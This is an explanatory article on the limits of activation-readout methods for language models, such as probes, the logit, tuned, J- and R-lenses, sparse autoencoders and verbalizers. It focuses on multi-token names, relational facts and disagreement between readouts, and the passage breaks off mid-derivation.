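# Limits of activation-readout methods: multiword entities, relational facts and disagreement between readout techniques

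## Activations, tokens and the main kinds of readout

A large language model turns input text into output text by doing arithmetic on long lists of numbers called activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an announcement by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, compares activations to neural activity in a brain because they carry information but are hard to decipher. Activation-readout methods take one activation and return something a person can read, such as a label, a ranked list of words or a descriptive paragraph. Researchers use these methods to find reasoning steps that a model never writes down and to check for behaviour that its output alone would not reveal.

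### Tokens

A model receives text as tokens rather than words. A program called a tokenizer cuts the text into these tokens, each an entry in a fixed vocabulary. Most vocabularies come from an algorithm called byte-pair encoding, which *SuperBPE* (Liu, Hayase and colleagues, 2025) describes step by step. The algorithm starts with single bytes (for English, single characters), counts all pairs of neighbours in a sample of text, and merges the most frequent pair into a new token. For instance, "t" and "he" at some point merge into "the". It then recounts and merges again until the vocabulary reaches the size its designers chose: roughly 130,000 tokens for Meta's Llama 3, 200,000 for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 250,000 for Google's Gemma.

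A string gets its own token only if it is frequent, so common words have one but most names don't. *Entity-aware Transformers for Entity Search* (2022) puts the number of distinct entities in Wikipedia at around 12 million. That is about 48 for every token in Gemma's vocabulary, which also has to include ordinary words.

A second obstacle is that standard byte-pair encoding splits the text at spaces before merging begins, and no merge can cross a split. "Search engine" and "black hole" therefore never become single tokens, however often they occur. This restriction isn't strictly necessary. Liu and colleagues lifted it partway through building a vocabulary, and a model trained with the result scored 4 percentage points higher on average across 30 tasks. But nearly all current tokenizers keep the restriction, and dropping it would still leave most of those 12 million names split into several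 tokens.

Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025), in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, used the tokenizer of the open Pythia models to count the tokens in a standard test set of labelled names. "France" is one token, "Eiffel tower" is three (Eif, fel, tower) and "Mandelbrot" is four. They found that 87% of the mentions in the set take two or more tokens, and the median is three.

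### The residual stream and the unembedding

The model converts each token into a vector, typically several thousand numbers long, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer reads the vector and adds an update to it. This running vector is called the residual stream, and each token position has its own. Part of each layer, the attention block, moves information between positions, so the vector at "tower" can also carry information about "Eif" and "fel".

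After the last layer, the model turns the final vector back into text using the unembedding matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The model rescales the vector (a step called normalization) and takes its inner product with every row to get a score for each token. If h is the rescaled vector and u is the row for "eight", the score of "eight" is u · h. Softmax converts these scores, called logits, to probabilities. The model then picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. "Black hole" has no row, so the model can only output it in two steps.

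Readouts mostly target the middle layers, where the vector is neither an input word nor a finished prediction. Their working assumption is that a concept corresponds approximately to a direction in activation space, and that the concept is more strongly present the further the vector extends in that direction. This assumption has held up fairly well. A model appears to have many more such directions than its vectors have numbers, so the directions overlap.

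### Four kinds of readout

A probe is a small classifier that takes an activation and returns a label for one question fixed in advance. Researchers train it on activations whose correct labels are known, without changing the language model. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, for example, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) gave the open model OLMo 3 32B prompts with nine numbered sentences and added an artificial vector to the activations of one sentence. They trained a probe on 288 labelled trials to identify the altered sentence from the activation at the very end of the prompt, then tested it on passages it had not seen. Probes take little compute and are often accurate, but this one can only return a number from one to nine.

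A lens takes an activation and ranks the whole vocabulary. The simplest version, the logit lens, applies the unembedding matrix to an intermediate activation as though it were the final one, so it needs no training. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. Before applying the unembedding matrix, the J-lens multiplies the activation by a matrix that approximates the average effect of the remaining layers on present and later outputs. Anthropic's researchers estimated one such matrix per layer from a thousand unlabeled prompts. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the J-lens surfaces "spider" in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, although that word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

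A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a dictionary of directions from activations. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the standard form, in which an encoder maps the activation x to a list of feature strengths, f = σ(Ex + b), and a decoder rebuilds the activation as Df + c. Here σ is a nonlinear function, such as one that sets negative values to zero. Training adjusts the matrices E and D and the offsets b and c so that the rebuilt vector is close to x while most entries of f are zero. The result is a short list of active features, each tied to one column of D and identified by a number instead of a name. A person or another model must then read the passages where a feature is most active and decide what it stands for. *VASAE* (2026) proposes anchoring the directions to vocabulary words during training, which would supply names, though presumably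 not for concepts the vocabulary lacks.

A verbalizer is a language model that takes an activation and describes it in sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) insert the activation into a fixed prompt where a token's vector would normally go, and the verbalizer continues from there. They train the verbalizer by rewarding descriptions from which a second model can rebuild the activation. Other methods fine-tune on questions with known answers, or simply prompt the model under study without any training. A verbalizer can write a multiword name such as "black hole" or state a relation such as who plays which instrument. It can also confabulate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that, for a text about a historical dynasty, the description may name a king whom the text never mentions.

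### Encoded, sayable, used

Suppose a readout returns "spider". People draw quite different conclusions from a result like that, and the conclusions need different evidence.

The weakest claim is that the information is *encoded*, meaning that some procedure can recover it from the activation. A successful probe establishes only this. In the experiment with nine sentences, Rubin and colleagues' probe reached 98.3% accuracy on an early training checkpoint of OLMo. When they asked the model itself which sentence had changed, it scored 11.1%, the same as guessing. In the released base model, the probe scored 99.1% and the model's own answers scored 89.6%, so the model did eventually learn to answer. Even an untrained network with random weights encodes the answer to some degree. The probe scored 37.2% on it, against 11.3% for a control with shuffled labels.

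A stronger conclusion is that the content is *sayable*, meaning that the model holds it in a form it could put into words if the prompt called for it. Lenses bear on this more directly than probes do, because they go through the model's own unembedding matrix. Lu, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Encoded but Not Decoded*, compared a probe, a logit-lens readout and the model's actual answers on the same sentences. In "John told Mary to leave", Mary is the one leaving. In "John promised Mary to leave" it is John, although "Mary" stands closer to the verb. On questions about sentences of the "promised" type, with two candidates to choose from, a small Qwen3 model gave these results:

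| Measure | Correct |
| --- | --- |
| Probe | 90.3% |
| Unembedding applied to intermediate layers | 66.7% |
| The model's own answers | 25.0% |

The exact sizes of these gaps may be unreliable, because the benchmark has only 48 items and the probe's score is inflated by using whichever layer and token positions worked best. The low answer score is harder to dismiss because it is well below the 50% expected from guessing, as one would expect from a model that picks the nearest noun. A much larger Qwen3 model also answered only 58.3% of a related set correctly, while the probe reached 100%.

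The strongest conclusion is that the model uses the content, meaning that its output depends on that content. Reading activations alone cannot establish this, so the researcher has to change the activation and see what happens to the output. There are a few basic ways to do so.

- Steering adds a concept's direction v to the activation: h becomes h + αv, where α sets the strength. Anthropic's researchers added the J-lens direction for "lightning" while Claude was reading a question about injected thoughts, and Claude reported a thought about lightning.
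- Ablation removes a direction. The researcher measures how far the activation extends along v and subtracts that part. If the behaviour survives, the model was probably not relying on that direction, at least not at that layer.
- A concept swap removes one concept's direction and puts another's in its place. The J-lens version measures how much of each of two directions the activation contains, exchanges the two amounts and leaves everything else as it was.

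The swap gives the most specific evidence, because it predicts a particular new answer. In Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the J-lens work for general readers, replacing "spider" with "ant" changes the answer about legs from 8 to 6. Replacing "France" with "China" changes the capital to Beijing, the language to Chinese and the continent to Asia. But swaps often fail. In a systematic test of swaps like the one from France to China, the predicted answer came first in 76 of 192 attempts, and in 101 at double strength. A failure is hard to interpret, because the model may not use the concept for that task, or the direction may be a poor match for the model's representation of the concept.

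A model can encode information that it makes little use of when it answers. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) took a probe that detects whether a model treats a statement as true and used an SAE to break the probe's direction into features. They then ablated features and counted how often the model's True/False answer flipped. Ablating features that had a large weight in the probe but no especially strong influence on the output flipped 6% of answers, compared with 1% for random features. Features that ranked high on both counts flipped 13% to 27%, though in five repetitions with resampled data the gap between these two groups was narrower, at 10.5% against 5.9%. Some of that gap is expected, because the second group was chosen partly for its influence on the output. The 6% figure is more informative because it shows that much of what this probe reads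 has little to do with what the model answers.

The J-lens can show a representation that the current task does not depend on. When Claude reads a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appears in the J-lens whether the task is to name the language or to continue the text. Swapping it for "French" changes the language Claude names and changes the famous author it offers from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but the continuation stays in fluent Spanish. Claude must be using the passage's language to write that continuation, but apparently through some other representation. The J-lens can also miss information that Claude is using. When Claude continues a text with lines of fixed width, it breaks them in about the right place, so it must be tracking their length. No numbers appear in the J-lens during this task, but they do when a question asks for the length. An empty readout is therefore weak evidence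 that the content is missing.

### Two problems

Most of the examples above are easy because "spider", "France" and "Spanish" each have a one-token name. In a harder example from *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026), the model has to complete a sentence with the name of the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. The answer is "event horizon", and the model should first infer "black hole". At layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B, the J-lens ranks "black" eighth. It cannot rank "black hole" at all, and "black" would fit "black coffee" equally well. Adding the directions for "black" and "hole" does not solve the problem, because the sum is the same for "hole black". Relations raise a similar difficulty. A list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" does not show that the spider has the eight legs, and if a passage mentions two people and two instruments,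 a list of all four words does not show who plays which instrument.

Readouts of the same activation can also contradict each other. *J-Space* (2026), a tutorial on the Hugging Face website, applies two lenses to a small Gemma model reading "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The J-lens ranks "spiders" first in layers 22 to 24, but "spider" becomes visible in the logit lens only after layer 26. At layer 23, the J-lens suggests that the model has already identified the animal, while the logit lens gives no sign of it. The logit lens may be missing content that is there, because it reads a middle layer as though it were the last. Or the J-lens may show an effect that this activation does not have in this prompt, because its matrix is an average over a thousand unrelated prompts. The two lists alone are not enough to determine which explanation is correct.

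## Lenses: turning an activation into a ranked list of tokens

The main lenses all finish the same way, with the model's own normalization and unembedding. They differ in what they do to the activation first. Write h for an activation, W for the unembedding matrix and norm for the final rescaling. A lens is then mostly a choice of matrix M in the formula

softmax(W · norm(Mh)).

### The logit lens and the tuned lens

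The logit lens leaves h unchanged, so M is the identity matrix. A pseudonymous blogger introduced it in 2020, using OpenAI's GPT-2, and found that the middle layers already produced sensible predictions of the next token. It can work because the final vector equals h plus the updates from all later layers, and the logit lens sets those updates to zero. This omits very little near the end of the model but may omit a lot in the middle.

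*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) documents two failures of the logit lens. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top-ranked token is often the input token in more than half of the layers. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens favours certain tokens whatever the text. The paper compares the lens's average probabilities over a large sample with the model's own averages, using KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The gap was 4 to 5 bits at most layers, compared with 0.0068 bits between the outputs of a small Pythia model and one 75 times its size.

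Their replacement, the tuned lens, learns a matrix A and a constant vector b for each layer:

tuned lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(Ah + b)).

Training starts with A as the identity and adjusts A and b, but not the language model, to minimize the KL divergence between the result and the model's actual next-token probabilities. This takes 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each. The tuned lens removed most of the bias and predicted the output much better than the logit lens did.

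But predicting the output is the wrong goal for a lens meant to show intermediate steps. In Anthropic's experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5, one two-step prompt has "Mars" as the unspoken intermediate and "red" as the answer. The J-lens shows "color", then "Mars", then "red" in successive layers, while the tuned lens shows "red" from 38% of the way through the model. If early signals are enough to guess the answer, training rewards the tuned lens for reporting that guess, even when the model hasn't computed the answer yet. In the earliest layers, A stays close to the identity, and nearly all of the tuned lens's advantage comes from b, which is the same for every input.

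The J-lens has replaced the logit lens and the tuned lens for reading intermediate steps. Anthropic's researchers assembled six sets of prompts, each with a known one-token intermediate that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, and scored each lens by how highly it ranked that token. The J-lens came first on all six. Its lead over the logit lens was small for two-step facts and for passages that evoke an unnamed idea, and large for foreign-language prompts, arithmetic, rhymes and misspelled words. The tuned lens came last, and it recovered almost nothing on the two sets where the next token was a full stop or a line break. On two-step questions, removing the J-lens direction for an intermediate disturbed the model's output about twice as much as removing the direction from either older lens. The tuned lens is the best of the three at predicting the next token, and the J-lens is the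 worst. The logit lens remains a reasonable choice in late layers because it needs no fitting.

### From a small change to the J-lens

Take the activation h at position t and add a small vector δ to it. Let z(t′) be the model's final vector at position t′, which is either t itself or a later position, because these models only pass information forward through the text. If δ is small enough, the final vector changes in proportion to it:

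change in z(t′) ≈ [∂z(t′)/∂h(t)] δ.

The bracketed term is a Jacobian, a square matrix whose entry in row i and column j gives the change in the i-th number of z(t′) per unit change in the j-th number of h. Multiplying the result by W gives the approximate change in every token's score, ignoring the final normalization.

This Jacobian is different for every prompt and every pair of positions. The J-lens uses the average:

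J = average of ∂z(t′)/∂h(t) over prompts, positions t and positions t′ ≥ t

J-lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(Jh)).

The derivation covers only a small change δ, but in the last line the lens applies J to the whole activation. The derivation doesn't guarantee that this will work, so the evidence for it has to come from tests like the ones above.

Averaging over contexts matters because the Jacobian from a single prompt mixes what a direction generally makes the model more likely to say with the direction's effect in that particular prompt. Pushing the activation towards "spider" should mostly raise the score of "eight" when the prompt asks how many legs a web-spinning animal has, and the score of "silk" when it asks what the animal makes. Averaging mostly removes these prompt-specific effects but keeps the effect on "spider" itself, which recurs across many contexts.

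Later tokens matter because an activation often contains a concept well before that concept affects the output. The prompt about the spider's legs ends in "webs is". If the activation at "webs" contains "spider", it has little effect on the prediction of "is", but it can affect the answer, which is predicted one position later. An average restricted to t′ = t would omit this later effect.

Including later positions helps less than one would expect from the argument for it. Anthropic's researchers got fairly similar results from all the variants they tried. In *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) fitted J-lenses to the open model Qwen3-8B and counted the combinations of layer and position where the intermediate concept appeared among the top ten tokens. The count averaged 18.7 with all pairs of positions, 17.1 with only t′ = t, and 15.0 with only strictly later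 positions. Both parts contribute, but the effect on the present position alone was enough to reach 91% of the full count.

Fitting the J-lens takes one forward pass and d backward passes per prompt, where d is the length of h. Each backward pass gives one row of J for every layer. For d = 4,096 and the thousand 128-token prompts that Anthropic's researchers used, fitting takes about 4.1 million backward passes, many of which can run in parallel. A J-lens fitted on ten prompts already beat the logit lens and the tuned lens. Once fitted, the J-lens needs only one more matrix multiplication per activation than the logit lens.

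*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) points out that Anthropic's published code departs slightly from the formula. The code sums over later positions instead of averaging, and skips the first 16 positions of each prompt because activations there have unusual statistics. Summing is mostly harmless. If all prompts have the same length and every pair of positions counts equally, it only multiplies J by a constant, which the normalization then removes.

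### One direction per token

A toy example shows how two lenses can rank tokens differently for the same activation. Suppose activations have three numbers, the vocabulary has four tokens, and h = (1, 2, 3). Suppose the later layers, on average, double the third number and move it to the first position, leave the second unchanged, and move the first to the third position. Then Jh = (6, 2, 1).

| Token | Row of W | Logit-lens score | J-lens score | J-lens direction |
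| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| spider | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 6 | (0, 0, 2) |
| ant | (½, ½, 0) | 1.5 | 4 | (0, ½, 1) |
| eight | (0, 1, 0) | 2 | 2 | (0, 1, 0) |
| the | (0, 0, 1) | 3 | 1 | (1, 0, 0) |

Each score is the inner product of the token's row with h or with Jh. The table omits normalization, which here would divide all the scores of one lens by the same positive number without changing their order. The two lenses rank the tokens in exactly opposite orders because the model represents "spider" in the third number at this layer, while the logit lens reads that number as "the".

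The last column follows from rearranging the formula. If u is a token's row, then u · (Jh) = (Jᵀu) · h, where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns exchanged. So the J-lens score of a token is the inner product of h with one fixed direction, Jᵀu. For the logit lens the direction is u. For the tuned lens it is Aᵀu, and the score also includes a constant, u · b, that doesn't depend on h. Each lens has one direction per vocabulary token, but the directions differ between lenses.

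The formulas show why all these lenses have trouble with "black hole" and with who plays which instrument. A name without a row in W has no direction, whichever matrix the lens uses, so extensions such as the template lens have to construct one another way. Relations are hard because a lens outputs only one number per token. If h is a sum of two parts, each token's score before normalization is the sum of its scores for the parts, which doesn't show how the parts are related. A Jacobian can be specific to one relation, and earlier work fitted a separate one to each, but the J-lens uses a single matrix per layer for all relations.

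### The J-space

A ranked list doesn't determine which concepts make up an activation. In the toy example, h is exactly 1.5 × spider + 2 × eight + 1 × the, using the J-lens directions in the last column. It is also exactly 3 × ant + ½ × eight + 1 × the. Both sums are possible because the example has four directions in a three-dimensional space. A real model has far more tokens than dimensions, so there are typically many ways to write any activation as a weighted sum of the model's J-lens directions.

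*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* therefore defines the J-space more narrowly, as the set of all sums of at most k J-lens directions with non-negative weights, where k is small. Each choice of k directions gives a cone, and the J-space is the union of these cones. The choice of k is somewhat arbitrary, but Anthropic's researchers usually set it to no more than 25 because they observed about that many directions meaningfully active at a time. The J-space component of an activation is the nearest point in the J-space, and an algorithm called gradient pursuit finds it approximately.

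The tokens in that component need not be the top-ranked ones. With k = 1 in the toy example, the nearest point to h uses "ant", although "spider" has the higher score. "Spider" scores higher because its direction is longer, but the "ant" direction is more closely aligned with h.

The J-space component accounts for at most 10% of the variance of the activations, but it has most of the effect on which concept a model names. Anthropic's researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. For each item, they also built a vector from the activations that follow "Tell me about" and the item's name, and split it into its J-space component and the rest. They then swapped one item for another using only one of the two parts, scaled to the same size. Swapping the J-space part brought the new item into the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials,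 compared with 5% for the rest and 88% for pure J-lens directions.

Some of that difference exists by construction, because the J-lens selects directions for their effect on the output. The 5% is more interesting because the remainder makes up about 93% of a typical concept vector, yet has almost no influence on which word the model names. Even that small influence seems to pass through the J-space, since it fell to zero when the researchers held the relevant J-lens coordinates fixed in every layer.

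### Why an average of slopes can act as a readout

An alternative to averaging slopes is regression, which finds the matrix B and constant c that minimize the average squared error between Bh + c and the final vector z. The best B is Cov(z, h) Cov(h)⁻¹, the many-dimensional version of dividing a covariance by a variance. Yan and colleagues show that J equals this B if the activations follow a multivariate Gaussian distribution.

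The proof is short when h is a single number. Let p be the density of h, with mean μ and variance σ², and let f be the function that the rest of the model computes.

1. The average slope is ∫ f′(h) p(h) dh. Integration by parts turns this into −∫ f(h) p′(h) dh, provided that f(h)p(h) goes to zero at both extremes.
2. For a bell curve, p′(h) = −(h − μ) p(h)/σ².
3. Substituting gives the average of f(h)(h − μ), divided by σ². That is the covariance of f(h) and h divided by the variance of h, which is the regression slope.

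The function f can have any amount of curvature, as long as it is differentiable and doesn't grow too fast. The Gaussian assumption is more restrictive, because real activations often have a few coordinates with enormous variance, as Belrose and colleagues noted. Yan and colleagues derive an exact expression for the error that non-Gaussian activations introduce. The curvature of f causes a second error, which no matrix can remove. In Qwen3-8B, both errors shrink towards the output, and Yan and colleagues offer this as the reason the J-lens does poorly in early layers.

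The proof also assumes that the final vector depends only on h, but it depends on the activations at other positions too, and those are correlated with h. Suppose the later layers get "eight" entirely from another position, in texts where h contains "spider". A regression would link the "spider" direction to "eight" because the two occur together, but the slope would not, since changing h would have no effect on "eight".

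So the equality probably fails in just the cases where the J-lens is most useful. If it held exactly, the J-lens should behave much like a lens fitted to predict the output. The tuned lens is roughly that, although it has a different training objective and targets only the next token, and it behaves quite differently from the J-lens. The regression result helps explain why an averaged Jacobian gives sensible words, but not why those words are intermediate steps rather than answers. A separate theory by Ostrow and colleagues may come closer to explaining this. As Petrowitsch and colleagues summarize it, the J-lens favours directions whose effects grow from layer to layer and stay consistent across positions and contexts.

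Yan and colleagues also measured the squared size of the Jacobian for each pair of positions to see which pairs dominate the average. They found that a small minority of pairs accounts for most of the total. Some of these link a position to itself or to its near neighbours. The others involve a few positions that influence many later ones or are influenced by many earlier ones.

That suggested dropping the weak pairs as noise. Keeping only the strongest 20% raised the average count of places where the intermediate concept appeared from 18.7 to 22.1, but keeping only 1% lowered it to 16.5. The largest gain was on foreign-language prompts, from 40.1 to 48.4, while results on two-step facts got very slightly worse. The count goes up whenever a concept appears in more places, whether or not the model uses it there, so these numbers are better evidence of a clearer readout than of a more accurate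 one.

### The R-lens and early layers

A survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), reports that the J-lens is useful from roughly 38% to 92% of the way through Claude Sonnet 4.5. In earlier layers, the token lists are mostly noise. Either those layers contain nothing the model could put into words, or they contain something that the averaged Jacobian fails to pick up.

The R-lens, which appeared in August 2026, is evidence for the second explanation. It uses the same formula as the J-lens but treats three operations inside each layer differently in the backward pass.

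- Normalization divides a vector by its own size. Making the vector longer doesn't affect the result, so the slope along the vector's own direction is zero and the ordinary Jacobian loses that part. The R-lens treats the size as a constant.
- A common nonlinear function, SiLU, multiplies a number z by a factor between 0 and 1 that itself depends on z. The R-lens treats this factor as a constant.
- Gated layers multiply two branches together. If both branches grow by 1%, the product grows by about 2%, so slope times input gives twice the actual output. The R-lens gives each branch half the credit.

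In each case, applying the new multiplier to the whole input gives the operation's actual output, which the ordinary slope generally doesn't. This partly corrects the mismatch that arises when a lens applies a rule for small changes to entire activations. The changes require almost no extra computation and don't alter what the model itself computes.

The developers compared the two lenses on several open models, using two-step facts, foreign-language prompts, evocative passages, misspellings and rhymes. They checked whether the intermediate concept was among the top ten tokens at each layer, then averaged the results over layers and categories. The R-lens had no advantage on the smallest models of the two architectures they tested. It did better on all the others, and its advantage grew with model size. The advantage was largest on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters.

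The R-lens and J-lens differ greatly on some prompts. For "The capital of the country where sushi originated is", "Japan" appears at layer 2 with the R-lens and at layer 14 with the J-lens. At "Jordan" in a sentence about Michael Jordan's sport, "basketball" appears at layer 4 with the R-lens and at layer 20 with the J-lens. At "Verona", the R-lens ranks "Italy" first around layer 5, while the J-lens ranks it below 1,000.

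"Japan" at layer 2 could be just an association with the word "sushi", which the model may not use later. In an ablation test on 30 two-step questions, the developers removed the intermediate's direction from the activation at the second-to-last token of the prompt and sampled each answer eight times before and after. On nearly all models, removing the R-lens direction reduced accuracy much more than removing the J-lens or logit-lens direction. This held even when they removed the direction only in the first half of the layers, except on two of the smaller models. The test is small and covers only one type of question, but it suggests that at least some of the early content affects the answer.

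A newer refinement, the J++-lens of Ayonrinde and Lindsey, combines a backward pass of this kind with a more selective average. Petrowitsch and colleagues describe it as sorting each layer's activations into eight clusters, averaging the Jacobian within each, and adding up the eight matrices with weights that can be negative. The result is again one matrix per layer, so reading an activation takes no more computation than before. Unlike the J-lens and the R-lens, the J++-lens needs labelled examples to set its weights, such as a question about the number of chambers in the organ that pumps blood, where the lens should show "heart". A good J++-lens score on questions of that type is therefore weaker evidence than the same score from either of the other two, because its developers chose the weights to bring out that kind of answer.

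## Why a name of several tokens is hard to read from one activation

When a name of several tokens appears in the prompt, the model receives a separate vector for each token. It must combine the vectors for "Michael" and "Jordan", for example, to represent one basketball player. When the model writes such a name, it produces one token at a time. Lenses are also limited to single tokens, because each of their directions corresponds to one output token, so no single direction stands for the whole name.

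A readout can miss a name for two reasons. The model may not have assembled the name yet, in which case the activation doesn't contain it and the remedy is to read a later token or layer. If the model has assembled the name, the activation may contain it in full, but the lens has no entry for it. Only the second reason applies when the prompt doesn't contain the name. For example, the event-horizon prompt contains neither "black" nor "hole", so the model has to infer the black hole from a description.

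### Assembling "Michael Jordan"

In "Michael Jordan", the activation at "Michael" can't identify the player because it contains no information about later tokens, and the next one could just as well be "Jackson". At "Jordan", attention in the early layers adds a component for "the previous token is Michael" to the one for "this token is Jordan". The feed-forward block in each layer, which processes each position separately, can then use the two components together to look up facts.

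Real models spread this work across many neurons, but a single simplified neuron shows how it could happen. Suppose "Michael" and "Jordan" each add 1 to the neuron's input, and the neuron is active only when its input exceeds 1.5. "Jordan" in a text about the river gives 1, and so does "Michael" followed by another surname, so the neuron stays inactive. "Michael Jordan" gives 2, so the neuron adds information about the player, such as basketball and Chicago, to the vector at "Jordan". It adds all of this at once because which fact is needed depends on the text that follows. Later attention then moves the relevant fact to the position where it is used.

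Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found this general pattern in Google's Gemma 2 models, and also found a sign of whether the lookup succeeds. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then searched SAE features at the last token of each name and found one that was active almost only on known entities and another that was active almost only on unknown ones, across all four types. "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men" activate the first feature, while "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men" activate the second. The pieces of "20 Angry Men" are as ordinary as those of the real title, so the features must respond to the combination.

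The chat version of the model also uses this signal. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the "unknown" feature in Gemma 2 2B, the model refused almost every question, but the change was very large, about twice the size of the activation itself. They avoided this problem in a second test by altering the model's weights so that no layer could write along the feature's direction, and refusals fell sharply. However, the two features only indicate whether the model has recognized an entity, not which one.

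### From pieces to words

Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, studied how Llama-2-7B assembles a word from its pieces. They chose words that have their own token, such as "cats", so that they knew what the result should look like, and fed them to the model in pieces, such as "ca" and "ts". At each layer, they checked which vocabulary token's input vector best matched the activation at the last piece. The original word was the best match for more than 80% of words at layer 15, and for 93.2% in at least one layer.

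Words that really consist of several tokens have no such vector to compare with. For these, Kaplan and colleagues inserted the last token's activation into a new prompt that asks the model to repeat a word twice. With activations from layers 5 to 7, the model wrote out the complete word in 64% of cases. It did so from at least one layer for 77.4% of words. The model may have no unified representation of the 22.6% it never wrote out, or the repetition prompt may not bring it out.

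The successes show that a single activation in an early layer often represents a whole word. Layers 5 to 7 are about a fifth of the way through this 32-layer model, whereas the J-lens becomes useful in Claude Sonnet 4.5 only after about 38% of its layers. Position matters too, since a simple classifier could tell real words from shuffled pieces with 89% accuracy at the last piece but only 61% at the piece before it.

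Models seem to assemble a word from its tokens in two steps. In 5,571 two-token words, the second token attended strongly to the first in the first two or three layers, and this attention then fell by up to 90%. The feed-forward blocks then supplied the word. Kaplan and colleagues split words such as "eating" into "eat" and "ing" and removed the feed-forward updates that matched the full word. These updates occurred in about 5% of layers. Removing them reduced recovery of the word from 85% to 18%, while removing random updates had little effect.

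Some of that drop follows from how they chose the updates, since they removed the ones in which the readout had already found the word. A test that measured a different outcome is more convincing. They split country names in two and asked the model for the capitals. It answered 88% correctly with no updates removed, 74% after they removed random updates, and 41% after they removed the updates that matched the country.

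### Token erasure

If the last token's activation contains the whole name, it might also contain the name's individual tokens. Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues tested this in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024), using linear probes on Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b. Each probe was trained on 428,000 tokens of general text to identify, from an activation at one layer, the current token, the next one, or one of the three before it.

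They then applied the probes to factual prompts, 5,063 of which Llama-2-7b had completed correctly. At the last token of a subject, such as "Wars" in "Star Wars", the probes quickly lost the ability to identify the current token or the preceding ones through the layers. This did not happen at other tokens, including "Star". The same loss occurred at the ends of about 80,600 multi-token words from Wikipedia.

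"Erasure" is a slightly misleading name. The drop shows that a linear probe trained mostly on other tokens can no longer find the separate tokens of the name. But a model that can repeat a word from this one vector, as Llama-2-7B often could in Kaplan and colleagues' experiments, must still be able to recover the word's spelling. The model has probably replaced "Star" and "Wars" with a representation of the film series, from which later layers can produce the tokens again. A readout that looks for the separate tokens may therefore miss the name even though the activation represents it.

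The effect is clear on average but unreliable for a single name. Feucht and colleagues used it to build a score that rises when the probes lose tokens inside a sequence and falls when they lose tokens outside it. They then used the score to search 500 Wikipedia articles for units that the model treats as words. For Llama-2-7b, the search returned about 1,800 sequences. Of these, 44.9% were multi-token words or names, but the search found fewer than 2% of the multi-token words in the articles. For Llama-3-8b, only 5% of the sequences were multi-token words or names. That model has a vocabulary four times as large, and many of its sequences were longer phrases or code, so the low figure may be partly because words and names were the wrong standard. Feucht and colleagues also tested only entities the models had learned, so the results don't cover names that are rare in or absent from a model's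 training data.

### A compound that the lens misses

Phrases made of ordinary words go through a similar process. *Contrastive Projection* (Tuomi, 2026) traced "hot dog" through Phi-2, a small open model from Microsoft. The method subtracts the activations for "The cold dog was" from those for "The hot dog was", which cancels most of what the two prompts share, and applies the unembedding matrix to the difference. Attention in the first layer copies "hot" to the position of "dog". The feed-forward block in layer 4 writes a food component there, which decodes to "fried". Attention in layer 5 then moves this component to the position of "was", where the model predicts the next word.

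To check this path, Tuomi replaced single activations in the "hot dog" run with those from the "cold dog" run and measured the probability that the next token was a food word.

| Position replaced | Layer | Probability of a food word |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 0.16 |
| hot | 2 | 0.13 |
| dog | 2 | 0.00 |
| dog | 20 | 0.13 |
| was | 2 | 0.16 |
| was | 20 | 0.00 |

Replacing the activation at "hot" makes little difference even at layer 2, because the activation at "dog" already carries the meaning of the compound. If the activation at "dog" is replaced instead, the model continues with "panting heavily". By layer 20 the information has moved to "was". This is good evidence for one phrase in one model, but Tuomi did not repeat the replacements on other phrases or models.

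In two other small models, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, no food word reached the readout's top ten at "dog". Averaging over five comparison phrases, such as "angry dog" and "stray dog", brought one into the top ten in Pythia but not in Qwen. Yet a probe trained on nouns such as "steak" and "poodle" classified the "dog" in "hot dog" as food with at least 99% confidence in both models and in Phi-2. So all three models had combined the words into the food meaning, but before averaging, the token readout did not show it in Pythia or Qwen. Even in Phi-2 the readout shows "fried" rather than "hot dog", because a lens can only represent the compound through related words that have their own token.

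### Saying a name one token at a time

The logit lens reads an activation as if the model were about to output the next token, so for "black hole" it can show "black" at best. The J-lens can show a little more because it includes effects on later tokens. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that "prompt injection", a type of attack on AI systems, appears as two separate entries, "prompt" and "injection". The reader still has to notice that the entries belong together, and many names begin with a piece that also fits other things. In one of the paper's examples, the J-lens shows "black" for blackmail, as it does for a black hole.

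Combining the pieces doesn't solve this. If d₁ is the lens direction for "black" and d₂ the one for "hole", then the score of their sum for an activation h is

h · (d₁ + d₂) = h · d₁ + h · d₂.

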